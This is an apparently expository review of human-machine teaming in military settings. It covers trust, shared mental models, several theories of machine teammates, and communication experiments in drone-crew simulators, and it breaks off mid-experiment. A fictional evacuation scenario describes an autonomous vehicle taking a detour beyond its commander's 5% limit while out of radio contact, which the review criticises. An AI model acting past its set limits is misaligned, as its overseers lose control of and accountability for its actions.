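# Human-machine teaming in the armed forces: communication, trust and non-technical skills

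## Human-machine teams and non-technical skills: the basic terms

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that have distinct, interdependent roles and work towards a shared goal. Many researchers use "human-autonomy team" or "human-AI team" to mean much the same thing. In the armed forces, the people may be a flight crew, an infantry section or the staff of a headquarters. The machine, or machine team member, is a software agent or robot, often in a role that a person used to hold. The term "team member" describes the machine's role and does not imply that it is loyal to anyone or can bear responsibility for what happens.

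The machines in these teams include vehicles, such as drones and ground robots, and decision aids, which sort sensor data or compare courses of action for a commander. The newest are agents that run on large language models (the programs behind AI chatbots) and can do some staff work, such as summarising reports or drafting plans.

People in these teams need technical skills, such as flying an aircraft or reading a radar screen. They also need non-technical skills, the social and mental skills that support technical work, including communication, situational awareness and decision making. Aviation crews have trained in these skills for more than four decades. It is unclear which of them carry over unchanged when a machine takes over a crew member's role, and which people have to learn in a new form.

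### Tools and team members

The definition of a human-machine team comes from research on human teams. *State of science* (Roberts, Webster and colleagues, 2021), a review of models of teamwork, finds three elements in most definitions of a team: two or more individuals, some interdependence between them, and shared goals. It also separates taskwork, the functions that each individual performs, from teamwork, the part of the performance that coordinates individuals. A navigator does taskwork when she works out a new route, and teamwork when she warns the pilot, before he asks, that the route will bring them close to another aircraft. A machine can be excellent at taskwork without doing any teamwork.

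Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with two machines on which a pilot's life may depend. An autopilot makes sophisticated decisions about stability in difficult conditions, but the pilot treats it as part of the controls. He sets a heading and an altitude and can easily check that the autopilot holds them. If an autonomous drone replaces his wingman, the pilot has to give up some control and cannot check each of the drone's choices as he could a heading. If the drone can also propose a different division of targets when the threat changes, and he can accept or refuse, the two are negotiating tasks. He then needs to know what the drone is about to do and why, and the drone needs the same information about him.

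Lyons and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated system does a narrow job that its designer programmed in advance. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations outside its original design. The researchers concede that the boundary is blurred, since every machine runs on algorithms, and that the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder".

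*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide by a British defence think tank and an American nonprofit, offers a more practical test, which is whether a feedback loop changes the behaviour of both the human and the machine. An operator's orders limit where a drone may fly and what it may do there. The drone classifies targets without help, and its classifications change what the operator decides next. Artillery has no such loop, because the crew knows what the gun can do and the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own that the crew must account for. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by an expert committee on military uses of AI, likewise does not count a gun, a helmet or a map as a team member, even if an infantry soldier relies heavily on it.

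The National Academies committee rejects the idea that calling a person and an AI system a team gives them the same authority or responsibility, and it reports general agreement among researchers that the human should be in charge. Some researchers still object to the word "team", and others want to reserve it for closer relationships. For example, *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* ties teaming to social bonding, which is not among the three elements in Roberts and colleagues' review.

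Much of what armed forces now call teaming would not meet the stricter criteria. In *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of British and American defence research, Patel, Boardman and colleagues (2025) describe the typical partnership as people and machines working alongside each other, each with separate functions in a predictable process. The older research on how people use ordinary automation remains a good guide to such arrangements, but it becomes less reliable as the machine gains freedom to choose.

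### Crew resource management and the UK's five skills

Crew resource management is the aviation tradition of training and assessing crews in non-technical skills. In the United States, it began with a workshop that NASA sponsored in 1979. According to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), researchers at the workshop attributed the human error in most air crashes to failures of communication between people, decision making and leadership. After a 1978 United Airlines crash, for example, investigators cited a captain who did not accept input from his juniors and a flight engineer who did not press his concerns hard enough.

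United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. Its designers borrowed from management seminars, so pilots diagnosed their own managerial style, and courses often used games unrelated to flying. Some pilots dismissed the result as "charm school". By the time NASA held another workshop in 1986, new courses were emerging that covered the crew as a group and topics closer to flying, such as briefings, situational awareness and stress. The name changed from cockpit resource management to crew resource management. The review *Crew resource management* records that other occupations where errors have serious consequences, including anaesthesia, air traffic control and nuclear power, also adopted the method. Military programmes developed separately.

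In the 1990s several airlines added modules on cockpit automation to their crew training. The modules taught pilots to verify and acknowledge every change to the flight computer's programming, and to fly by hand when they were busy instead of reprogramming it. Observers on ordinary flights found that a significant percentage of pilots did not follow this advice. Helmreich and colleagues take this as a sign that good ideas taught in the classroom are not always applied in flight. It also shows that working well with a machine was a training problem long before anyone proposed making a machine a member of the crew.

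British military flying uses the older word "airmanship" for the non-technical skills that a crew needs to operate an aircraft safely, from planning to debrief. Allsop and Hurcomb (2025), in *'Airmanship' on the Radar*, a Royal Air Force study that surveyed 234 aircrew instructors, list the five skills that UK military flying training adopted after work with subject matter experts:

- situational awareness
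- decisiveness
- communication
- resource management
- mental capacity

Resource management means making good use of the people, equipment and time available. Mental capacity is, roughly, the attention a person has to spare while flying. Sets of non-technical skills differ slightly from one part of aviation to another. The *Crew resource management* review, for example, names leadership and teamwork, which the British set does not list separately. Trainers and researchers drew up these lists for human crews. Roberts and colleagues note that most models of teamwork likewise came from studies of all-human teams, and they doubt that those models will fit mixed teams without substantial change.

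### Situational awareness and shared mental models

Situational awareness has a precise meaning, which the American engineer Mica Endsley gave it in the 1980s. Allsop and Hurcomb set out her three levels:

1. Perception: a person notices the relevant things around him or her and their current state.
2. Comprehension: he or she understands what those things mean for the goal at hand.
3. Projection: he or she can predict what they will do next.

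When a pilot's uncrewed wingman turns away from the formation, the first level of situational awareness is seeing it turn. At the second level, she understands that it has detected a radar and is avoiding it, which leaves her left side without cover. At the third, she expects it to return in about two minutes and plans for the gap. A novice may see as much as an expert but not understand why it matters, and an instructor who knows at which level a trainee went wrong can choose a remedy to suit. Situational awareness is important for safety. Allsop and Hurcomb cite an analysis of commercial aviation accidents from 2000 to 2016 in which poor situational awareness was the most common human-factors cause.

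A machine that chooses its own actions gives the pilot much more to predict than an autopilot that follows her settings, because she must also work out what the machine will do next.

A crew also needs a shared mental model, which is a common understanding among its members of the task, the roles and the likely course of events. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models*, explain that theorists value shared models because members with similar models can anticipate one another's responses and coordinate when there is no time to talk. Lyons and colleagues divide the content of a shared model into the team's equipment, the task and its procedures, the members' strengths and weaknesses, and the ways members depend on each other. They add that a shared model does not require everyone to know everything. A team that passed all information to every member would waste its time and its radio links,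 and would have little reason to employ specialists.

Evidence that such models help comes from experiments like *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew a series of missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how the elements of the task related to one another, and did the same for teamwork. The researchers then measured how closely partners' ratings matched. Pairs with more similar models of the task or the team worked together better and performed better. However, the participants were novices in a game, and the study does not show how to develop such models in a squadron. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, working at a US Navy training centre, address training in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*. They propose that shared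 models turn into situational awareness across the whole team, and they derive training strategies from that proposal.

The word "shared" needs some care when the team includes a machine. A researcher can compare students' answers on the same rating form, but a drone's software may hold nothing comparable to a human's picture of the mission. In practice, the useful measure is often how well the person predicts the machine and how well the machine's design allows for what the person will do.

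### Trust, and two ways for a machine to fail

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in circumstances that are uncertain and leave the person vulnerable. Trust is therefore relevant only when something depends on the agent.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. People tend to rely on machines they trust, but workload and confidence in their own ability also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. In experiments, a questionnaire about trust and a count of how often people accepted a machine's advice therefore measure different things, and one can change without the other.

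Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the machine is in a given situation. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In one of their examples, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. More trust would have helped in the mills and done harm on the ship, so a training course designed simply to raise trust in a new system has the wrong aim.

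Calibrating trust involves more than setting one overall level of confidence in a machine. Lee and See use "resolution" for how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of machine capability, and "functional specificity" for how far it attaches to particular functions. A soldier whose trust is high in both might let a robot vehicle follow a dry road unattended, watch it closely in mud, and never let it judge whether a group of people by the roadside is hostile.

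A crew therefore has to know which part of the machine has gone wrong. An automation failure is a fault in equipment such as displays or data links. An autonomy failure is a fault in the machine team member's own understanding or decisions. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* describes an experiment that deliberately caused both. Three-person crews operated a remotely piloted aircraft, with participants as navigator and photographer. The researchers told participants that the pilot was a synthetic agent, but it was a trained experimenter in another room who used a restricted vocabulary to sound like a computer. Researchers call this method a Wizard of Oz experiment. In the automation failures, a crew member's display stopped working properly while the crew dealt with a particular target. In the autonomy failures, the supposed agent behaved abnormally.

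Display failures and faulty agent decisions call for different responses. When a display fails, the person using it usually has a chance of noticing, and a colleague with a working screen can read out the missing numbers. When the agent's decisions are at fault, its messages may look normal, and asking it for clarification may only repeat the error. Someone needs the situational awareness to notice that the agent's actions no longer fit the situation, and must then say so, which is where the flight engineer of 1978 fell short.

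### Why the question needs several kinds of evidence

Most experiments in this field resemble the two described here, with students at a simulator or a hidden person playing the machine. Their great strength is that researchers decide which failure each crew meets and when, and can compare crews that differ in only one respect. But nobody is in danger, and participants have not spent months getting used to the machine.

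*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experimental studies of human-AI teaming from 2015 to 2025. Games supplied a substantial share, as did aviation, military operations, emergency response and healthcare. The review finds a shift since 2020 towards applied settings with higher stakes, but still calls for studies that follow teams over time and in their real context. Because the studies differed so much, the review did not grade their quality, so its counts show which areas researchers have studied but give little indication of how firm the findings are.

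Military units gain experience with real machines over long periods, which laboratory studies lack, but they seldom have a comparison group. No matched unit carries out the same mission without the drone, and a new machine often arrives together with new tactics and new people. Accident figures do not solve the problem. Helmreich and colleagues found that airline accidents were so rare, and crew resource management courses so different from one another, that the accident rate could never show whether the training worked. They turned instead to observers on ordinary flights and surveys of pilots' attitudes. Research on human-machine teams has to do something similar. Experiments can establish that a certain failure disrupts a crew, but field trials, accident investigations and operators' accounts are needed to learn whether crews in service meet that failure and how they respond.

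## Theories of what makes a machine a team member

Researchers need an account of what the machine should do in a human-machine crew before they can test whether the crew works well. Most theorists take that account from research on human teams and ask how much of it a machine can manage. Two proposals from 2026 start elsewhere, one with how soldiers work with military dogs and the other with how commanders give orders to subordinates. Almost all of this work is argument with few measurements, though experimenters can take hypotheses from it.

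### Klein's ten challenges

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues published the best-known list of requirements for a machine team member in 2004, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They began with joint activity between people, in which what each party does depends on what the others do. It rests on a usually unspoken agreement, which they call the Basic Compact, to work towards common goals, keep one another informed well enough to coordinate, and give notice if they have to drop out. A machine gunner who has to stop firing shouts a warning, because the riflemen are moving on the assumption that he is covering them. A supply robot that halts with a flat battery and sends no message breaks the compact, even if its software works as designed.

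Entering the compact is the first challenge, and Klein and colleagues thought no machine, then or in the foreseeable future, could do so as fully as a person. The other nine are more specific. To coordinate with an infantry section, the supply robot needs an adequate model of what the soldiers intend, and it has to pick up signals that their plans have changed. The soldiers must be able to see its status and intentions easily, predict its actions and direct it. It should take part in negotiating goals, for instance when the section wants ammunition at once and the only quick route is under fire, and its planning software should let people work on a plan with it while the plan is still unfinished. The robot must also help manage everyone's attention and limit the effort that coordination takes. It should hold back a routine battery report during a firefight, but send it while there is still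 time to fetch another battery.

Meeting some of these challenges makes others harder to meet. Klein and colleagues saw that an agent that adapts to its partners becomes harder for them to predict. A robot that has adjusted to one sergeant's habits may confuse the corporal who takes over from him. Klein and colleagues give no method for deciding how much predictability a crew should give up for a more flexible machine.

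### Observable, predictable and directable

Jeffrey Bradshaw, one of Klein's co-authors, later worked with Matthew Johnson and others on a shorter set of requirements. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they advise designers to start with how person and machine depend on each other, and to build whatever supports those dependencies. The requirements are that each partner should be observable, predictable and directable.

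A partner is observable if its teammates can see its status and what it knows about the task and its surroundings. A mine-clearing robot, for example, should mark on the engineers' map both the ground it has searched and any strip it missed because mud covered its sensor. If the map shows only the robot's route, the engineers may assume the missed strip is safe. Designers often use Chen and colleagues' transparency levels to decide what such a display should include.

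A partner is predictable if the others can rely on its actions when they plan their own. Suppose an uncrewed truck at the rear of a convoy always stops where it loses its radio link. If a hill blocks the link, the driver in front knows to look for the truck behind that hill. A truck that sometimes stopped and sometimes tried another route might reach its destination more often, but the driver could not plan around it.

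Directability means that each partner can change what the other is doing during the task. A company commander should be able to move a reconnaissance drone from a bridge to a tree line without recalling it and loading a new mission. The drone's software should also be able to prompt her to look at an image it cannot classify.

*There Is No "AI" in Teams* (Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues, 2021), a University of Maryland report, links two of these requirements to trust. People base trust on what a partner has done and is doing, which they must be able to observe, and on what they expect it to do next, which they can judge only if it is predictable. Directability matters when that expectation turns out to be wrong, because the commander's doubts about the drone are of little use if she can no longer redirect it.

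### Communication, coordination and adaptability

Research on human teams has also identified skills that help teams whatever their task. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, call them transportable competencies: communication, coordination and adaptability. Of these, the British list of flying skills names only communication. Stowers and colleagues do not think a machine needs every human social ability to be a good partner, but they found that machines in 2021 had gaps in all three competencies.

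Machines could already recognise speech and take turns in a conversation. But neural networks, which tended to perform best at the task itself, were poor at explaining how they had reached a result. Stowers and colleagues add that a machine needs some model of what its human listener has understood, or it cannot judge what to tell them.

Language models have since removed much of the difficulty with words, and a machine can now take an order in ordinary English and read it back. But the human and the machine may still understand the order differently. According to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, researchers still measure shared understanding only from the human side, with questionnaires and rating scales, and have no agreed definition of understanding in a machine. A correct read-back is therefore weak evidence of what the machine will do when the order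 no longer fits the situation.

Coordination means organising what team members know and do so that it serves a common goal. It requires partners who can predict and redirect each other and who have common knowledge of the past and present. If a section came under fire at a farm yesterday, its members can say "the farm" today without giving a grid reference, but a machine with no record of the incident would need one. Stowers and colleagues found the largest gap in implicit coordination, where shared mental models let members coordinate without messages. A machine that needs explicit instructions becomes a burden when everyone is busy.

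OpenAI Five, a set of five neural networks, beat a team of human champions at *Dota 2*, a battle game for teams of five. The networks did worse when they had human partners, and Stowers and colleagues cite research that attributes this to their having trained only with other machines. Skill at coordinating with one kind of partner evidently does not guarantee skill with another. The same may be true of people, so a pilot who coordinates well with a human wingman may still have to learn to coordinate with a drone.

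Adaptability means adjusting a team's methods when its circumstances change. In a mixed team, either the human or the machine can change the machine's role. People do not always divide work well between themselves and automation, but if a machine takes over a task because its software rates the operator as overloaded, she loses a decision, perhaps at the worst moment. Machines could detect that conditions had changed, but they could identify the reasons only within the range of their training data. This limit matters in war because opponents try to create conditions that nobody has trained for.

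### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers think that calling a machine a team member does harm. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that only humans form teams, and that machines can assist a team without belonging to it. Carter-Browne and colleagues, who disagree, divide such objections into three. The first is that people may look for human qualities in the machine and reject it when it lacks them. The second is that a machine cannot take part in trust, because trust requires both sides to suffer if it breaks down. The third is that machines are too inflexible for teamwork.

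The first objection gives some reason for worry in a military unit. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, repeats a press report from 2009 about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot, although armies buy such robots to keep soldiers out of danger. Soldiers may become attached to a machine for a trivial reason. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in the way its software weights familiar data. Soldiers could easily conclude that it has grown attached to him and treat it like a military dog.

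Differences in risk and responsibility strengthen the objection to calling a machine a teammate. A human wingman who abandons his leader risks his life and a court martial, while an autonomous drone risks neither, and a person has to answer for what it does. A pilot who expects loyalty from a drone because it is called a "teammate" is relying on a motive it does not have.

Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that Groom and Nass's reasoning is circular, since they define team members as human and then conclude that machines cannot be members. Carter-Browne and colleagues instead define team members by interdependence and distinct roles, which machines can have. They want machines to be open about being machines and about their limitations, so that people do not expect them to be anything else. They concede that an AI system has no emotional trust, but argue that it can estimate a colleague's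 reliability from past results. They also argue that it can be vulnerable, because it may be unable to reach its goal if a teammate does not do their part.

The reply works for the definition but is less convincing on vulnerability, since a drone that fails to reach its goal loses nothing that matters to it. But the word "team" does not have to imply shared danger, as long as training makes this clear to the people who rely on the machine.

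Lyons and colleagues distinguish machines that help one person with their own task, machines that fill a place in the team, and machines that support the team as a whole. A route planner for the navigator belongs in the first group and raises few of these worries. The dispute is mostly about machines that fill a place in the team, such as the autonomous wingman.

Armed forces have made the dispute harder to settle by using "human-machine teaming" loosely. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, gives the example of an operator who flies a drone with image-recognition software and strikes a target the software has found. This fits the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 description of such teaming, which requires only that people, AI and robotics work together effectively in a fighting system. Yet the drone and its operator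 do not share a model of the mission, and the drone takes no part in deciding who does what.

Rickli and colleagues place human-machine arrangements on a continuum from tool to team. They would reserve "team" for the far end, where machines have the social abilities that human teamwork requires. A human-factors expert they interviewed thought human teamwork was the wrong standard because machines differ too much from people. The expert's view is more practical for training, because soldiers have to coordinate with whatever machines they are issued.

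### The handler model

Wood accepts that machines are not people but thinks "user" is the wrong word for someone who works with an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow. He proposes "handler", the term for a soldier who works with a combat dog, because a dog is trained and usually reliable but can still act against its handler's wishes. He rejects two other comparisons from the military literature. Comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers assumes too much unpredictability and brings in the moral wrong of using children. The centaur, half human and half horse, suggests a machine that extends its operator's will, which hides the possibility that it will do something the operator did not intend.

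His argument depends on an account of trust by the psychologists Malle and Ullman, who found that people use the word to mean that a partner is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. The first two qualities make up performance trust, and the last two make up moral trust. A targeting system may find and hit vehicles every time but take no account of civilians standing next to them, so asking soldiers only whether they trust it would mix up their answers about performance and morality.

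Wood then argues that trust does not require transparency. People trust one another without seeing how the other's mind works, and a dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why it behaves as it does. What the owner has is familiarity. So Wood would have the handler stay with an AI system throughout its life:

- During design, developers may add explanations of the system's output, which can help a handler who already knows the system.
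- During training, the handler sees the data and the mistakes, and tries to trick or break the system in order to learn its limits.
- During deployment, officers give their orders to the handler, who judges whether it is safe and lawful to use the system and must stop a strike if it is not.
- After the mission, the handler helps technicians to find faults and has a say in retraining.

This makes one identifiable person responsible for the system's mistakes, as a dog handler is for deciding when to take off the muzzle.

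Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A mistake by one dog is usually confined to that dog, but one fault in a networked AI system can appear on many vehicles at once. A dog may fail because it panics, whereas software may fail because of jamming or because an enemy has tampered with its training data. Handlers also grow fond of dogs, and such attachment would be a drawback with equipment that commanders must be willing to lose. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program and moving the program from one vehicle to the next, so that the handler keeps the same partner when a vehicle is lost.

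The weakest part of the model is Wood's confidence in the handler's "gut feelings". He cites research in which pet owners could tell when something was wrong with their animals but were worse at predicting what the animals would do. A frightened dog also shows its fear, whereas software may give no sign before it fails. An update may also change the software's behaviour overnight, leaving the handler's experience partly out of date. Wood has no data on whether people who have watched an AI system in training predict its failures better than people who have only read its manual, though an experiment could test this.

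### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues focus more on the commander. The debate on autonomous weapons has for years centred on "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. They take it to mean that a person supervises the system directly and can intervene. They object that this requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, that it slows decisions, and that it makes little sense to build an autonomous machine and then withhold its autonomy.

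Their alternative, meaningful human command, rests on the distinction in military doctrine between command and control. In Australian doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do. Under mission command, the philosophy that most Western armies claim to follow, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, its method and the result she wants, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine be such a subordinate, within limits. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders set out in advance what a weapon may do, much as patients write instructions for future medical care.

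Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier needs surgery at once, and enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander tells an autonomous ground vehicle by voice to evacuate the soldier. The vehicle offers a fast route across open ground, a partly covered track, and a slow, well-hidden route. She chooses the covered track and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If it has to make a detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify her and recommend what to do. The vehicle confirms the mission and its limits before it leaves.

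On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and informs her. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle is in a radio dead zone, so its message does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise Bunker's 2020 assessment of how far the principles of mission command can apply to machines. Bunker thought that risk acceptance applied, that mutual trust did not, and that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative applied in part. Hepworth and colleagues think that all of these apply except mutual trust, though they consider the machine's understanding and initiative only functional. They exclude mutual trust because the vehicle does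 not trust the commander, even though she can have confidence in it.

They cite recent advances in AI, but their example is invented, and it ends well. If the casualty had died on the detour, the commander would have had to answer for a decision that went beyond her stated limit and that she learned of too late to prevent. Their claim that machines are suited to accepting risk is also doubtful. The vehicle can estimate the probability of detection, but only the commander can accept the risk in the sense of answering for the result.

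### The same evacuation under a handler

The differences between the two models show up if a handler is added to the story.

Under meaningful human command, the commander talks directly to the vehicle, and it reports back to her. She has to state her intent without leaving gaps that would be dangerous if the vehicle took her words literally, and check its confirmation for omissions. With a handler, she gives the order to him, and he turns it into instructions for the vehicle. He may also have to tell her that the vehicle is unfit for the job, so he needs to be willing to contradict a superior, which crew resource management tries to teach.

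*Who decides.* Both models keep a human in charge, the arrangement that US military cadets preferred in a study by Lushenko and Sparrow. In Wood's model, the handler makes the important decision before departure, when he judges whether the vehicle can cope with the particular track and enemy. In Hepworth and colleagues' model, the commander sets limits and lets the vehicle decide within them, though in the story it also decides beyond them when the radio fails. Wood places responsibility on a single handler, while Hepworth and colleagues leave it with the chain of command and the unit's system of controls. Wood's model makes it easier to say who is answerable, but a soldier could be blamed for a fault that developers put into the software long before he saw it.

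On training, Wood wants handlers to have long experience with one system, including its failures. Hepworth and colleagues ask for realistic exercises in which commanders learn a machine's limits and how to communicate with it, and their fictional vehicle goes through training and certification in the months before the operation. The approach of Hepworth and colleagues suits large numbers of machines better. Ukraine was losing more than 10,000 drones a month in 2023, according to a report that Rickli and colleagues cite, and no handler could get to know each of those individually. Familiarity is possible on that scale only if many drones run the same program, and then one fault affects them all.

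### The co-learning model

Neither proposal says much about how the partnership changes while a mission is under way. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, try to capture this in equations. Their model has four dimensions: autonomy that can be raised or lowered, several layers of oversight, feedback in both directions, and joint decisions in which each side states its confidence. It tracks six quantities over time, namely the human's expertise, the AI's competence, shared situational awareness, trust, the human's mental workload, and the authority that the human has delegated. The equation for authority, *U*, is the clearest example:

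rate of change of *U* = *k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*

*T* is trust, *S* is shared situational awareness, *σ* is uncertainty in the environment, and the three *k*s weight them. Authority grows as trust and shared awareness grow, and uncertainty counteracts this growth.

Maathuis and Cools ran the model on an imaginary cyber attack against air defences in a coastal city. A planner and an AI system have an hour to judge whether the expected harm to civilians, such as the loss of hospital data links, is proportionate to the military advantage. For about 30 minutes both sides learn, authority rises, and the balance is barely lawful. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce the AI's autonomy in an orderly way. Authority drops sharply and the military advantage falls with it. The proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the hour, so the planner would have to delay,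 replan or abort.

The 44% follows from numbers that Maathuis and Cools chose, not from tests with a crew. With their starting values, the contribution of shared awareness (0.35 × 0.25) exactly cancels the reduction for uncertainty (0.25 × 0.35), so at first the AI's authority rises because of trust alone, even if that trust is misplaced. The workload equation also appears to contain a sign error. As printed, it subtracts the share of work still done by hand, so delegating more to the AI would increase the human's load, although the text says delegation reduces it. The model is useful for showing how trust, workload and authority might affect each other and how abruptly a team could lose its balance, but its numbers are no guide to how much authority a real planner should delegate.

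### What theory cannot settle

The theories differ on which behaviours matter most. Wood puts familiarity ahead of transparency, whereas Hepworth and colleagues name two-way communication as a basic requirement for command. Klein bases his list on the Basic Compact but does not otherwise rank its items. To choose between the theories, researchers would have to give some crews better explanations and others more hours with the machine, then compare how the crews cope when it fails.

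Existing experiments are a poor fit for that comparison. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments by team structure. They found five main types under a single definition of human-AI teaming and doubt that findings transfer safely from one type to another. In 34 experiments, one person worked with one AI system, which Carter-Browne and colleagues would not count as a team because they require at least three members, two of them human. The most common human role, in 18 studies, was to accept or reject a recommendation. That resembles the work of a staff officer with a decision aid more than that of a handler or of a commander whose vehicle is out of radio contact.

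It is also uncertain whether people can learn these behaviours in a way that improves results. Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues, in which people worked with a robot on a simulated search-and-rescue task that included structured exercises in learning from each other. The exercises improved participants' understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve team performance. An instructor who tested only that understanding could have judged the training a success.

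## Laboratory experiments on communication in mixed drone crews

Testing these theories requires a record of what crew members tell one another and when. Nancy Cooke and her colleagues at Arizona State University and a nearby research institute have collected such records since the early 2000s by studying crews in a drone simulator. A crew normally has three people, but in some experiments a machine, or a person posing as one, replaces the pilot.

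In *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield*, Cooke and Myers (2009) described to the US Air Force the plan for a software pilot. They define coordination as sending information unasked ("push") and asking for it ("pull") in a timely and adaptive way. Eight years of data had shown that human crews kept improving after each member had mastered their own job. Members' shared knowledge of the task and the team improved at first but could not explain the crews' growing skill. Cooke's group therefore studies a crew's thinking through its messages, unlike researchers on shared mental models, who study what each member knows.

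Cooke and Myers wanted a software pilot both as a training partner and as a research instrument. Human crews vary widely, and a pilot that always asked for and sent information in the same way would remove some of that variation. The Air Force stopped funding the software before it had flown with people, but development continued, and the US Navy's research office supported the later experiments.

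### One target, message by message

The crew has 40 minutes to photograph as many targets as possible. An ordinary mission has 11 to 13 targets, spread over five restricted zones that the drone must enter and leave at set points. The hardest missions have 20 targets, which leaves two minutes for each, including flying time. The navigator has the map and the restrictions that apply at each waypoint. The pilot controls altitude and airspeed. The photographer sets the camera and has a folder of sample pictures showing good photographs. Nobody can photograph a target alone, and the crew members can communicate only by typed chat.

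Cooke's group describes communication at each target as a sequence of information, negotiation and feedback. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019), a master's thesis from the same laboratory, reproduces the "cheat sheets" that taught students how to word their messages for a synthetic pilot. For the information step, the navigator might write to the pilot, "The next waypoint is H-area. It is a target." In the same message, the navigator gives an airspeed limit of 50 to 200 knots and states that there is no altitude restriction and that the drone has to come within five miles.

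The photographer and the pilot then negotiate, because only the photographer knows what height the camera needs. She might write, "Raise altitude above 3000 feet for H-area." The pilot adjusts the aircraft or explains why it cannot. Once she has compared her picture with the samples, she gives feedback, such as "Got the photo. Let's go." Without that message, the pilot does not know whether to stay or move on.

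The cheat sheets also show how the synthetic pilot could misunderstand information sent in parts. Suppose the navigator writes that the next waypoint, SEL, is an exit. Before he can add that it has no restrictions, the photographer asks for an altitude above 3,000 feet, meaning for the target they are still flying over. The pilot may apply her request to SEL and then read that there are no restrictions. A person would probably ask which waypoint she meant, but the synthetic pilot did not confirm what it had understood. The instructions on the sheets were therefore to put everything about a waypoint into one message, in full sentences without abbreviations.

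### How the researchers measure a crew

The simplest measure of communication is the anticipation ratio, the number of pushes divided by the number of pulls. The navigator pushes when he sends the altitude limit before the pilot needs it, and the pilot pulls when it has to type "altitude?". A crew that sends 24 pushes and 16 pulls in a mission has an anticipation ratio of 1.5. A higher ratio usually means that members foresee one another's needs, and it saves time because a pull takes both a question and an answer.

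The ratio can mislead if one member behaves very differently from the others. If the pilot sent 12 of those 16 pulls and none of the pushes, the two people sent 24 pushes and only 4 pulls, a ratio of 6. The crew's figure of 1.5 would then reflect the pilot's habits more than those of the two people.

Target processing efficiency measures how well the crew handles each target. The crew starts with 1,000 points per target and loses one for every second the drone spends within the target's radius, and 200 for a bad or missed photograph. A separate mission score accounts for the rate of good photographs, missed targets, and time spent with warnings or alarms showing. The researchers also create problems during a mission and record whether the crew overcomes each one, a measure they call team situation awareness.

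Determinism measures how rigid the timing of a crew's messages is. The researchers divide the mission into one-minute windows and note which members sent a message in each. In minute 5, say, the navigator and the pilot wrote and the photographer was silent. If the same thing happens in minute 12, the two minutes match. If minutes 13 and 14 also match minutes 6 and 7, a three-minute sequence has repeated, and the matches form a diagonal line on a chart with time on both axes. Determinism is the share of all matches that lie on such lines:

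determinism = (sum of *l* × *P*(*l*) over lines of at least the minimum length) ÷ (sum of *l* × *P*(*l*) over all lengths)

Here *l* is the length of a line and *P*(*l*) is how often lines of that length occur. If a chart has 200 matches and 104 of them lie on lines, determinism is 52%. Determinism ranges from 0%, when no sequence repeats, to 100%, when the crew's messaging repeats perfectly. The measure does not depend on what the messages say, and it counts shared silence as a pattern like any other.

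### A human pilot whom the crew took for a machine

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, summarise three experiments with this simulator. One tested whether merely believing that the pilot is a machine makes a difference. Sixty people formed 20 crews, and each crew flew five missions. In every crew, the pilot was a randomly chosen participant who typed ordinary English. In ten crews, the researchers told the navigator and the photographer, without the pilot's knowledge, that the pilot was synthetic.

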